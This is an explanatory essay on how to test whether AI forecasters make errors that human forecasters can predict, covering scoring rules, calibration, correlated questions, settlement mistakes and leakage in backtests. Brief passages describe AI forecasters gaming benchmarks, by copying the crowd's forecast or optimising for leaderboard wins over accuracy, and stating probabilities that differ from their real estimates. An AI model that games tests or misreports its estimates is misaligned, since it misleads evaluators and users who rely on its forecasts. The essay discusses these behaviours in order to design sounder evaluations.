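# Testing whether an AI system is epistemically efficient relative to human forecasters

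## What it means for an AI to be epistemically efficient relative to humans

An AI system is epistemically efficient relative to a group of people when nobody in the group can predict which way its estimates will be wrong. In forecasting, these estimates are probabilities of events such as elections and wars. Efficiency differs from accuracy because the forecaster with the best average record in a field can still make errors that others can predict, while one who knows very little may make no predictable errors.

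Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that a July 2026 analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a forecasting benchmark called ForecastBench, suggested that AI systems had drawn level with the best human forecasters. It also reports that in September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time. Both results concern average scores, but an organisation that pays people to review an AI's forecasts needs to know whether those people can still find errors before the outcomes are known.

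### Forecasts and scores

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 attached to a question with a definite answer. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a system from the startup FutureSearch that searched the web for five minutes and then estimated a 7% chance that American respiratory infections would halve by 2040. No single outcome can show that 7% was right or wrong, so forecasters' scores have to be based on many questions.

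The usual measure is the Brier score: the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, averaged over questions. Lower is better. A forecast of 7% costs about 0.005 if the event fails to happen and about 0.865 if it happens, while a forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. If the true chance is $q$ and the forecast is $p$, the expected score is

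$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2.$$

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even when the forecast is exactly right. The second is the penalty for misstating the chance. This penalty is zero only when $p=q$, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. Because the error is squared, small errors add little to the expected score. A forecast that is off by 0.1 adds only 0.01.

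A forecaster is calibrated if the events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) imagine an algorithm that forecasts rain a year ahead, giving an 80% chance for each of ten winter days in one city and 20% for each of ten in another. It then rains on eight of the days in the first city and two in the second. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, even though they don't distinguish between days within a city. The mayor of the rainy city complains that the forecasts for her sunny days were too pessimistic, since those days were as sunny as anyone else's. Her complaint fails because nobody could have picked out the sunny days beforehand. Likewise, an error counts against a forecaster's efficiency only if someone could have predicted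 its direction in advance.

The standard human benchmark is superforecasters, people with a sustained record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, summarised by Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. The other common benchmark is prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum, typically a dollar, if an event happens. A price of 63 cents on a one-dollar contract therefore implies roughly a 63% chance.

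### The definition

The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment. His entry in an online encyclopaedia, Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, defines an agent as epistemically efficient relative to a person, within a domain, if that person cannot predict directional biases in its estimates. (Instrumental efficiency is the companion notion for actions: the person cannot think of a strategy that would serve the agent's goals better than the one it chose.)

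*Superintelligent* (Yudkowsky, 2016) defines a superintelligence as a system that is far better than all humans, or at least impossible to beat, in every cognitive domain. Yudkowsky gives the example of such a system estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. We should not assume that it knows the exact number. But a person who expected it to overestimate the number by 10% would need a reason, and the system could follow the same reasoning and apply the same correction.

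Epistemic efficiency is modelled on short-term prices in heavily traded markets. Investors cannot reliably predict 10% moves over a month in the shares of America's largest companies, even though share prices can be badly wrong and can correct sharply. Somebody who makes steady money from a simple strategy of selling options has probably not found a way to predict such moves; more likely, they are making small gains before a large loss. Yudkowsky wants people who claim they can correct an efficient agent's estimates to face at least that much scepticism. He does not think all economic institutions are efficient in this sense. Corporations are not, because a company can persist for years in a mistake that many traders recognise but cannot profit from correcting.

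The definition has a compact formal version. Let $Y$ be the outcome, $p$ the AI's forecast, and $h$ any information available to the human group when the AI made the forecast. The AI is epistemically efficient relative to the group if, for every such $h$,

$$E[Y \mid p, h] = p.$$

The equation means that, across all cases in which the AI forecast $p$ and people knew $h$, the average outcome is $p$. For yes-or-no questions, the average outcome is the share of events that happened. If this average is larger than $p$ for some $h$, a forecast of $p$ is predictably too low whenever people know $h$. Any test of the equation also tests an assumed model of what correct estimates look like, which is the joint-hypothesis problem.

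One consequence is easy to derive. Let $q$ be any forecast that the humans could construct from $h$. Write $Y-q$ as $(Y-p)+(p-q)$ and square it. The cross term averages to zero, because under efficiency nothing in $p$ or $h$ predicts the error $Y-p$. That leaves

$$E[(Y-q)^2] = E[(Y-p)^2] + E[(p-q)^2].$$

So an efficient AI never has a worse expected Brier score than the humans, and its lead equals the average squared distance between its forecasts and theirs. That lead could be tiny if good human forecasters are already near the limit of what anyone can predict, a possibility Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* considers. Its author gives about 70% to the opposite view, that AI will go far beyond them.

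A forecaster can also be efficient while knowing very little. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes a population in which half the individuals are certain to have an outcome and the other half are certain not to, but no observer with limited computing power can tell the halves apart. The best feasible forecast is 1/2 for everybody. That forecast is off by 1/2 every time, but no such observer can predict in which direction. Similarly, each digit of π is fixed, but *Logical Induction* (2016), a theoretical work on assigning probabilities to mathematical claims, explains that 10% is the appropriate probability that a very distant digit is a 7, as long as the digits are hard to predict. A reasoner with much more computing power could do better, so a forecast of 10% is efficient relative to some groups and not to others.

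For real people the equation asks too much. It rules out every pattern linking $p$ and $h$ to the outcome, including patterns that no person could spot or use. A weaker version starts from the set $C$ of corrections that people can actually make, where a correction is any rule or judgement that turns $p$ and $h$ into a revised forecast. The AI is efficient in the weaker sense if no correction in $C$ improves the expected score:

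$$E[(Y-c(p,h))^2] \ge E[(Y-p)^2] \quad \text{for every } c \in C.$$

If $C$ contained every possible function of $p$ and $h$, this would be the original equation again.

Computer scientists have developed concepts closely related to the weaker version. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues study, requires a predictor to be calibrated within every group that a specified class of tests can identify. A richer class gives a stronger guarantee. *Logical Induction* models the opponents as traders. A trader could exploit the market if prices failed to reflect a pattern that some efficient method could find, so prices that resist exploitation must come to reflect such patterns.

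### Two signals

Accuracy and efficiency can differ greatly, as a small example shows. Suppose the chance of an event depends on two signals, A and B, each either favourable or unfavourable, with all four combinations equally likely. The AI receives only A, and people receive only B.

| Signal A | Signal B | True chance | AI's forecast | Humans' forecast | AI's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| favourable | favourable | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 too low |
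| favourable | unfavourable | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 too high |
| unfavourable | favourable | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 too low |
| unfavourable | unfavourable | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 too high |

Each side makes the best use of its own signal. When A is favourable, the event's chance is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.7, so the AI forecasts 80%, and 80% of the events it gives that forecast happen. Its expected Brier score is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The humans are also calibrated, but their expected score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A forecaster with both signals would have an expected score of 0.15.

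The AI is therefore calibrated and far more accurate than the people, but it is not efficient relative to them. A person who holds signal B and sees the AI's forecast knows that it is 0.1 too low if B is favourable and 0.1 too high if not. Correcting for this improves the score from 0.16 to 0.15. The person does not need to be a good forecaster or to have seen A, since A can be inferred from the AI's forecast. A cleverer AI would not help, because B cannot be inferred from A.

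The correction improves the score by 0.01, while the AI leads the humans by 0.08, so readers could not tell from a table of average scores that the correction exists.

People who hold the missing information can improve on the AI's forecast only if they also know how to use it. Suppose a committee averages the AI's forecast with the human one. The averages are 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, in the order of the table, and their expected score is 0.175, which is worse than the AI's alone. If these people could correct the AI's forecast only by averaging, the AI would be efficient relative to them in the weaker sense, even though the equation fails.

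If the four true chances are instead 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the two signals are equally informative. The AI and the humans each forecast 0.7 or 0.3, and both score 0.21. This is accuracy parity, meaning equal average scores on the same questions. Yet the AI's forecast is now off by 0.2 every time, and anyone who knows B can tell in which direction. A person with both signals would score 0.17. In this pair of examples, the AI's predictable error is larger when it matches the humans' accuracy than when it exceeds it.

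Parity means that the AI and the human forecasters have the same average score, and superiority means that the AI's average score is better. In either case, the humans may still be able to improve on the AI's forecasts. In reports of actual results, "parity" often means only that the data showed no clear difference, which is a weaker claim than a tie. For example, Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes the July finding on ForecastBench as AI agents being statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters.

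Hospital data provide a real counterpart to the two signals. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) examines decisions to admit or discharge 3,617 emergency patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. It compares physicians' decisions with the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a standard risk score built from nine recorded characteristics. If admitting a patient counts as predicting that the patient would come to harm or need urgent intervention, the physicians were right for 55% of patients. A rule that admitted everybody with a score above 7 was right for 79%.

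The researchers then paired patients who were identical on all nine characteristics and swapped the physicians' decisions within each pair. If physicians knew nothing useful beyond the nine inputs, a swap should be as likely to remove an error as to add one. Among 1,000 identical pairs, 42 swaps added errors and 2 removed them (p < 0.001). The physicians therefore had useful information that the algorithm lacked, even though they were less accurate than it was.

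The 55% understates how well the physicians did, because they deliberately admitted too many people and so caught 99% of the patients who went on to have a bad outcome, against 73% for the rule. A nine-item score is also easier to beat than a current AI system with web access. The result still shows that the pattern in the table occurs in practice. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) came closer to the formal definition, which holds the forecast fixed. It grouped patients by risk score and found that the physicians' decisions still predicted bad outcomes at most score levels.

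In chess, computers seem to have become superior to humans about a decade before they became efficient relative to them. According to Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, computers began always beating humans in about 2006, but human advice kept improving their play until around 2016, when teams of humans and computers began to lose to computers alone. The second date is uncertain (the entry notes that it needs a citation), and Yudkowsky's main entry is more cautious about whether every odd-looking engine move is secretly good. Still, an engine can be far stronger than any master and have a weakness that masters can see.

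A commenter on Yudkowsky's entry doubts that efficiency matters much, because few arguments about superintelligence rest on it and neither an AI's economic value nor the safety problem changes sharply at that threshold. According to the commenter, the only thing that does is how hard it is for humans to do anything useful. A reply on the same page concedes that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than an argument needs. For forecasting, though, the threshold matters because it determines whether people can still do anything useful.

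### What a claim has to fix

The claim that an AI is epistemically efficient must, among other things, specify a domain before it can be tested. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. But about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the AIs of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if a particular party wins, and experts there still thought AI was below the top superforecasters. An AI shown to be efficient on traditional questions would therefore need separate evidence of efficiency on conditional ones.

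Whether an AI is efficient depends just as much on which humans it is compared with. Yudkowsky advises ordinary chess players to treat a modern program as efficient, because they will never spot a mistake in its moves. He makes an exception for an international grandmaster with hours to think. In forecasting, the comparison group might be the general public, superforecasters working alone, superforecasters who can pool their views, or specialists in the question's topic. An AI could be efficient relative to the public and still make errors that a specialist would catch.

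A claim of efficiency also has to specify the information set, which is everything a forecaster could have known when the forecast was made. If people may use private knowledge, as the physicians did by examining their patients, efficiency is much harder to achieve than if both sides work from the same documents. The claim also has to state how much people may see of the AI, such as whether a superforecaster only reads its forecast or can also ask it follow-up questions. Dwork and colleagues distinguish auditors who see only cases and outcomes, those who also see the predictions, those who can query the predictor on new cases, and those who can read its code. Withstanding the last two kinds is much harder, and the researchers prove, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, that it can require a far more complex predictor.

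Finally, a claim of efficiency needs a date, because both the available information and the AI systems change. If someone corrects today's forecast after reading tomorrow's newspaper, that does not show the forecast was inefficient. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* contrasts a 1985 chess engine, in which a person could notice a quirk such as moving the queen too often, with a 2015 engine, in which an unaided amateur could not. A result for one version of an AI is weak evidence about earlier versions, and later versions can get worse in particular areas.

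### Why a capable enough system might be efficient

The case for expecting efficiency from very capable systems generalises the reasoning about hydrogen atoms. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's entry argues from two premises. The first is that the AI would correct any bias it knew about. The second is that a superintelligence is by definition better than humans at predicting the remaining error in its own predictions. So if humans could predict an error in its estimates, the system could predict it too and would already have corrected it.

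The argument depends mostly on the premise that the system can find the bias, and this premise has two gaps. The first is that it ignores differences in the information available to the AI and to humans. The hydrogen example works because anyone capable of the reasoning can work out why to expect an overestimate. Signal B, however, is evidence, and an AI that never receives it cannot work it out by reasoning. Yudkowsky partly acknowledges this in his entry, noting that efficiency requires an agent always to be able to learn a model of the world at least as accurate as any used by a human or human institution.

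The other gap in the argument is the word "better". A system might predict its own errors better than humans do on average and still miss a particular error that a human would catch, just as a superhuman chess engine can have a weak spot. The argument needs the system to be efficient at finding errors, not just superior to humans at it. If "better" is read that strictly, the premise assumes for error-finding what the conclusion asserts for forecasting. The argument does make efficiency reasonable to expect as systems improve and gain access to more of what people know, but it doesn't show that any particular system is efficient.

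The other premise is that the system corrects what it finds, so that the number it reports reflects what it has worked out. Developers might train a system to give answers that users find agreeable, or to be cautious about extreme probabilities, and either could leave a known bias in place. Telling the Future, whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, reports that current forecasting agents sometimes fail to apply probability correctly, are too confident in their reasoning, or miss connections that other forecasters would make. A reviewer who recognises one of those flaws in a particular forecast, and can tell whether it makes the number too high or too low, has found a predictable error.

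## What every test must assume about the right answer

Anyone who claims to have found a predictable error needs a standard for what a correct forecast would have been, and that standard can be wrong. Economists have argued about this problem with share prices since at least 1970, and much of what they learned applies to an AI's forecasts.

### Normal and abnormal returns

Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, called a market efficient if its prices "fully reflect" all available information. He added that this definition can't be tested as it stands, because nobody can observe whether a price reflects a piece of information. Economists can observe returns, but to judge them they need a model of the return investors would normally expect on a share, given its risk. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the one the model predicts. The joint-hypothesis problem for share prices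 is that if something known beforehand predicts abnormal returns, either prices didn't fully reflect it or the model is wrong.

A textbook chapter, *Perfect and Efficient Markets, and Classical and Behavioral Finance*, gives an example. If investors consider 10% a fair annual return on a share and expect it to trade at $55 next year, an efficient market prices it at $50 today. Suppose someone then proves that the expected return is really 20%. The market may have overlooked something, or investors may have wanted 20% from this share all along, for reasons the model leaves out. A believer in efficient markets can always choose the second explanation and keep looking for the right model, possibly without ever finding it.

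Sometimes a market appears inefficient because the pricing model is wrong. Fama's sequel, *Efficient Capital Markets* (1991), recounts a 1974 finding that outsiders could profit from news of heavy trading by company insiders for up to eight months after the news became public. A later study traced these profits to the pricing model. Insiders' purchases mattered more in small firms, whose shares tend to earn more than the model predicts, so the outsiders seem to have been collecting the usual return on small firms. In other cases, the data aren't enough to determine whether the market is inefficient or the model is wrong. For example, share returns over several years are partly predictable, but either irrational swings in prices or rational changes in the return investors demand would produce this pattern. Fama concluded that market efficiency "per se is not testable".

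### From prices to probabilities

In the simplest pricing model, today's price is the expected payoff divided by $1+r$, where $r$ is the normal return. The disputes are mostly about $r$. The condition for an efficient AI, $E[Y \mid p, h] = p$, doesn't include $r$, because nobody needs a return for holding a forecast. People also eventually observe the outcome of a yes-or-no question, whereas the payoff from selling a share next year depends on another market price, which may be wrong too.

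Moskowitz (2021), in *Asset Pricing and Sports Betting*, studied sports bets for similar reasons. The bets carry no economy-wide risk, and betting does not determine the result of the match, so researchers can detect mispricing without a disputed model of returns. He found price patterns that rational pricing could not explain, but they were too small to cover trading costs. An AI's probability is even easier to test, because prices, even in prediction markets, can include risk premia and other distortions.

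Other assumptions remain. Let $a$ be the answer recorded for a question and $b$ the probability that the AI would state if accuracy were its only aim. The error that a tester records is then

$$a - p = (Y - b) + (a - Y) + (b - p).$$

Here $Y-b$ is the error in the AI's best estimate, $a-Y$ is any mistake in settling the question, and $b-p$ is the gap between what the AI estimates and what it states. A tester who blames the whole error on poor forecasting assumes that settlement and reporting contributed nothing. The tester must also make an assumption about how errors on different questions are related, which determines whether chance could explain the average error. Another assumption, about what each side knew, determines whether anyone could have predicted the errors.

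### Correlated questions

Suppose an AI gives a 70% chance to each of 100 events, and 60 of them happen. If the questions are independent, the standard error of the share that happens is

$$\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 100} \approx 0.046.$$

The shortfall of 0.10 is about 2.2 standard errors ($z \approx -2.2$), so the tester rejects the hypothesis that the AI is calibrated at the usual 5% level. Anyone who called the AI overconfident seems to have been right.

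Now suppose that every pair of outcomes has a correlation of $\rho = 0.05$. This multiplies the variance of the share by $1+(n-1)\rho$, which is 5.95 for 100 questions. The standard error rises to 0.11 and $z$ is about −0.9, an unremarkable result. The questions carry only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho} \approx 17.$$

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) credits this correction to the statistician Leslie Kish, who published it in 1965. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), which applies the formula to repeated answers from a language model, notes that the effective number can never exceed $1/\rho$. With a correlation of 0.05, that limit is 20, so a ten-point shortfall stays within one standard error no matter how many questions the tester adds.

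A single election can produce a correlation of 0.05 between outcomes. Suppose the 100 events are policy decisions, each with an 80% chance if one party wins and a 60% chance if its rival does, and each party is equally likely to win. Before the election, 70% is the right probability for every decision. The correlation between any two outcomes is $0.1^2/(0.7 \times 0.3)$, or about 0.048. If the rival wins, about 60 of the events happen, even though the AI made no error that anybody could have predicted. In the original example, a correlation of only 0.0024 would bring $z$ back inside the usual limit of 1.96.

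In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the 2024 American presidential election as an example of such a shared cause. They add that an event like the COVID-19 pandemic is likely to affect almost every question of practical importance. A shared cause could also make many forecasts about AI progress wrong at once.

Correlation can also be negative, for example when several questions are about rival candidates for the same post. Assuming independence then overstates the standard error, so testers may mistake a real error for chance.

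### Mistakes in settling questions

Testers usually treat the recorded answer as the truth. But Paleka and colleagues point out that Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, has repeatedly settled questions wrongly or controversially. They also cite an error rate of 1–5% in an earlier project that settled questions with an AI search tool.

Error rates of this size matter most for confident forecasts. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of answers goes into the record the wrong way round, at random, events with a true chance of $q$ appear to happen with frequency

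$$q + \varepsilon(1-2q).$$

If 5% of the recorded answers are wrong, events with a true chance of 95% appear to happen 90.5% of the time. An AI that correctly says 95% therefore looks overconfident by 4.5 points. On 1,000 independent questions, that gap is more than six standard errors. Adding questions makes the false alarm worse, because the standard error shrinks while the bias stays the same.

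Wrongly recorded answers can also make a useless correction look useful. Paleka and colleagues show that when a constant share of answers is wrong, a forecaster can get a better logarithmic score (another proper scoring rule when answers are correct) by capping its extreme probabilities than by reporting the probabilities it believes. A reviewer who pulled every forecast towards 50% might then seem to be correcting the AI while only compensating for wrong answers in the records.

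Non-random mistakes are harder to allow for. Suppose the people who settle the questions belong to the same forecasting platform as the human competitors and interpret ambiguous wording the same way. The humans would then appear to foresee outcomes that the AI missed, when they only knew how the platform interprets its questions.

### What each side knew

Fama's 1970 review sorted tests of market efficiency by their information sets. Weak-form tests use only past prices, semi-strong tests add other public information, and strong-form tests check whether anyone profits from private knowledge. Insiders who profit from secrets refute the strong form but not the semi-strong form.

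Likewise, a reviewer who improves an AI's forecast after a private call to an official has not refuted a claim about public information, so the tester must assume that reviewers used only the permitted information. This is hard to verify because people cannot easily list everything that shapes a judgement. Fama regarded full efficiency as an extreme hypothesis that nobody should expect to be literally true, and he used his categories of information to find the level at which the hypothesis failed. A tester could do the same by first restricting reviewers to public documents, then letting them use private knowledge in a later round.

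The assumption can also fail in the AI's favour. In a backtest, where an AI forecasts events that have already happened, Paleka and colleagues found that web searches limited to earlier dates can still return pages with later information. This leakage can hide inefficiency. In the earlier example with two signals, if the AI had found the outcome online, the holder of signal B would have had nothing to correct, even though the same AI's forecasts of future events could still be corrected.

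### What the forecaster was asked to report

With a yes-or-no question, it is clear what number the forecaster should give. Forecasts of quantities, such as prices or casualties, are more ambiguous because the forecaster must reduce a range of possible values to one number. Fama noted in 1970 that the expected value is only one such summary, and that the idea of efficiency gives it no special status.

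Suppose a quantity has a lognormal distribution (its logarithm follows a bell curve) with a median of 100 and $\sigma = 1$. A few very large values pull the mean up to $100e^{1/2}$, about 165. A forecaster who knows this distribution perfectly and reports the median will be too low by 65 on average. That is a serious bias under squared error, because the mean is then the best report. In a test on 100 independent quantities of this kind, the bias would be about three standard errors.

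The median, 100, is the best report under absolute error. Its expected absolute error is about 113, compared with 126 for the mean. The mean will also be too high 69% of the time, so a critic who counts how often forecasts are too high or too low would call a forecaster who reports the mean biased and one who reports the median unbiased.

Real forecasters differ in whether they report a mean, a median or a mode. *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt, 2019) examined nearly 4,000 answers to a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey that asked people what they expected to earn in four months. The answers failed the rationality tests when treated as means or as medians, but passed when treated as modes. The mode is the single most likely value, which would be only 37 in the lognormal example. Forecasts of American output by the Federal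 Reserve's staff passed as means but failed as medians and as modes.

Forecasters may also mind errors in one direction more than the other. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2002), in *Estimating Loss Function Parameters*, developed a way to test forecasts without knowing how much more. They start from a family of loss functions, which state how costly each error is. For an error $e$, equal to the outcome minus the forecast, the loss is

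$$L(e) = \begin{cases} \alpha\,|e|^k & \text{if } e \ge 0 \\ (1-\alpha)\,|e|^k & \text{if } e < 0. \end{cases}$$

When $\alpha = 1/2$, the loss is symmetric and, up to a constant, equals squared error if $k=2$ and absolute error if $k=1$. The ordinary rationality test assumes squared error and checks whether anything known in advance predicts $e$. For other values of $\alpha$, even a perfectly rational forecaster makes errors that fail this check. If $k=2$, such a forecaster's errors should be unpredictable once each is multiplied by the weight the loss gives to errors of that sign.

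In *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005) applied the method to 108 participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of American economic forecasts. Ninety of them had underpredicted output growth on average. Tests that assumed squared error rejected rationality at the 5% level for 19 to 56 forecasters, depending on which variables the researchers used to predict the errors. When the tests allowed for asymmetric loss, most of the rejections disappeared. Two of the sets of variables produced seven and five rejections, when chance alone would produce about five. The required asymmetry was modest. A typical value of $\alpha = 0.4$ means that a forecaster minds overpredicting growth one and a half times as much as underpredicting it.

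Asymmetry of the same size can distort probabilities. Suppose an AI believes that an event has a 60% chance, but treats squared errors as one and a half times as costly when the event happens as when it does not, perhaps because its developers penalised missed warnings. The number that minimises its expected loss is

$$p = \frac{1.5 \times 0.6}{1.5 \times 0.6 + 0.4} \approx 0.69.$$

As in the example of the 100 questions, an AI like this would give probabilities of about 70% to events that happen about 60% of the time. Although it has used its information perfectly well, its stated forecast is inefficient under the definition, because anyone who knows about the asymmetry can predict the direction of the error. Elliott and his co-authors were asking whether economists are rational, and asymmetric loss is a good defence of their rationality. For someone who has to rely on an AI's stated probabilities,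 asymmetric loss only explains the error and suggests an easy correction.

The Survey of Professional Forecasters never told participants what to optimise. Testers of an AI can reduce this ambiguity by asking for a mean or a median and announcing the scoring rule, but training or selection may still reward something else. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who structured his answers to maximise his chance of winning, at the expense of accuracy on individual questions. An AI could do the same by assuming that one party will win an election and adjusting every related forecast to match. Developers who keep whichever version tops a leaderboard may unintentionally select for such overconfidence.

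Patton and Timmermann show in *Testable implications of forecast optimality* that a tester who cannot find out what the forecaster was trying to minimise can still test the forecasts, provided the tester can assume more about how the outcomes behave. These assumptions replace some of the ones the tester would otherwise make about the forecaster.

### Human consensus as the answer key

When outcomes are slow to arrive, a test can instead score an AI against human forecasters' current beliefs. Paleka and colleagues noted in June 2025 that ForecastBench used the human crowd's forecast as its standard on questions that had not yet settled. They warned that an AI could get a perfect score on these questions by looking up and copying the crowd's forecast.

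If a test of efficiency treats the crowd's forecast as the right answer, only an AI that repeats that forecast can pass. Let $c$ be the crowd's forecast and $p$ the AI's. The AI's penalty is $(c-p)^2$, which is zero only if it agrees with the crowd. Whenever it disagrees, people who know $c$ can predict the direction of its supposed error with certainty, so it fails the test. An AI that repeats the crowd's forecast would pass even if the crowd were badly wrong.

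This answer key also penalises an AI for being better than the crowd. If the AI is efficient relative to the crowd, its lead in expected Brier score equals the average squared distance between their forecasts, as derived earlier. When the AI is scored against the crowd's forecasts, that same quantity becomes its penalty. Suppose the true chance of an event is 80%, the AI forecasts 80% and the crowd forecasts 60%. Scored on outcomes, the AI's expected Brier score is 0.16 and the crowd's is 0.20, so the AI leads by 0.04. Scored against the crowd's forecast, the AI has a penalty of 0.04 and the crowd has none.

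Using real outcomes removes the circularity. Paleka and colleagues propose measuring how much an AI improves on the crowd's forecast, even if the AI can see that forecast, so an AI gets no credit for copying it.

### Assumptions by type of test

The table lists the main tests, the result that would count against efficiency in each, and the assumptions that matter most. Every backtest also assumes that no information leaked.

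| Test | Result that counts against efficiency | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Average scores | People score better than the AI | Both sides had the permitted information and answered the same questions |
| Calibration | Events happen more or less often than the AI stated | The tester knows roughly how correlated the questions are, and the answers are correct |
| Rationality test with squared error | Something known in advance predicts the errors | The AI was reporting a mean |
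| Rationality test with flexible loss | No single degree of asymmetry explains the errors | The AI's loss function belongs to the chosen family and stays the same |
| Encompassing test | A human forecast helps predict the outcome once the AI's forecast is known | The human forecast used no later or forbidden information |
| Human correction | Revised forecasts score better than the originals | Reviewers had no later information, and the score matches what the AI was asked to report |
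| Betting against the AI | Bets at the AI's probabilities make a profit | The profit is too large to be luck on a few related events |
| Comparison with a market price | The AI's forecast differs from the price | The price equals the correct probability |
| Comparison with human consensus | The AI's forecast differs from the consensus | The consensus is correct, which is the point in dispute |

### When a joint test is still informative

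A defender of an AI could use any of these assumptions to explain away a failed test. Fama faced the same objection in 1991, when he asked whether the joint-hypothesis problem made research on market efficiency uninteresting and answered with "an unequivocal no". His best evidence came from event studies, which track share prices in the days around an announcement. Shares in takeover targets rose by more than 15% on average over three days, when the normal return was about 0.04% a day. Even a tenfold error in a model's estimate of the normal return would hardly affect the conclusion that these returns were abnormal.

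Some failures of an AI would be just as clear. If only 20 of the 100 events the AI gave a 70% chance had happened, the shortfall would be about 4.5 standard errors even with a correlation of 0.05 between outcomes. The correlation would have to exceed 0.30 for the shortfall to be within the usual limit.

Smaller errors are informative only to the extent that the tester trusts the assumptions. Suppose a tester initially thinks that an AI is equally likely to be efficient or inefficient. An efficient AI fails the test 5% of the time if the assumptions hold. The failure rate is 80% if the AI is inefficient or the assumptions are false. If the assumptions have a 50% chance of holding, an AI that fails the test still has a 35% chance of being efficient. That chance falls to 14% if the assumptions have a 90% chance of holding, and to 6% if they are certain to hold. Checking the assumptions can therefore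 be as useful as collecting more forecasts.

Several of these assumptions can be checked without knowing whether the AI is efficient. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025), a study of weather forecasting, measures the correlation between the errors of successive forecasts instead of assuming they are independent. The correlation was 0.08 for forecasts 35 days ahead and below 0.01 for those up to 15 days ahead, and the study adjusts its significance thresholds to account for it. For an AI that forecasts world events, a tester could repeat the test in periods that do not share a major election, or have a second team settle a sample of the questions without seeing the forecasts.

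Such excuses can also be tested. If asymmetric loss explains a forecaster's errors, the same asymmetry should explain them whichever variable the tester uses to predict them. The flexible test by Elliott and colleagues rejects rationality when different variables imply very different asymmetries, so asymmetric loss cannot excuse every pattern of error. Their explanation also suggests that economists with less reason to avoid one kind of error should show less bias. In a small sample from another survey, the ordinary test rejected rationality at the 10% level for none of the six academics, one of the 12 industry forecasters and six of the 15 bank forecasters. That fits the explanation, but the sample is too small to establish it.

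The same assumptions can let a flawed AI pass a test. Elliott and colleagues calculated that a bias of 3.5 standard errors could go virtually undetected by the ordinary test if a sufficiently asymmetric loss function offset it. An AI that overstates the chance of events could also look calibrated if the people settling the questions were too quick to decide that events had happened. Dimitriadis and colleagues point out that these tests check only a necessary condition for rationality, and that the result can depend on which variables the tester chose. For example, an AI's errors may be unrelated to last month's polls, but a specialist might still be able to predict them from a variable the tester left out.

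## Choosing the questions, the human opponents and the information each side gets

Before collecting forecasts, a tester must decide whether to ask about the future or the past, which questions to ask, which people to compare the AI with, and what information each side may see. A poor choice can make an inefficient AI look efficient or give one side an advantage unrelated to forecasting skill, and statistical analysis can rarely correct these problems afterwards.

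### Future events or past ones

A prospective test asks about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so no outcome can leak. But by the time the questions settle, developers may have replaced the AI. AIs tested in different months will also have answered different questions. A backtest gives results immediately, and the tester can repeat it on each new version.

A backtest can use only human forecasts recorded at the time, such as market prices. People cannot forget an election they lived through, so a tester can't ask them now to correct an AI's forecast of it. A test of whether reviewers can improve an AI's forecasts after reading them therefore almost always has to be prospective.

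A question's presence in a backtest can reveal its answer to the AI. Paleka and colleagues imagine a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. If it appears in a backtest run in 2025, the answer must be no, because nobody could have confirmed a yes before 2026. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset, and at least 10% in another, gave away their answers this way. Testers can avoid the problem by keeping only questions for which any possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the backtest.

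Questions written from news articles after the event cause a related problem. Articles mostly report things that happened, so the wording of a question can give away its answer. One dataset built this way asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Nobody would have asked that beforehand, so an AI can guess that the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues trained a small, older language model on the wording of such questions, without giving it any news. It chose the correct answer from four options up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. A tester can run the same check on any set of questions.

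Web search is harder to control. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's date filter on 393 settled questions from tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus, restricting results to pages from before each question opened. A language model then checked about 100 pages per question. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the question opened, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%. One page contained an article from 2016, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned a North Korean missile launch in December 2023.

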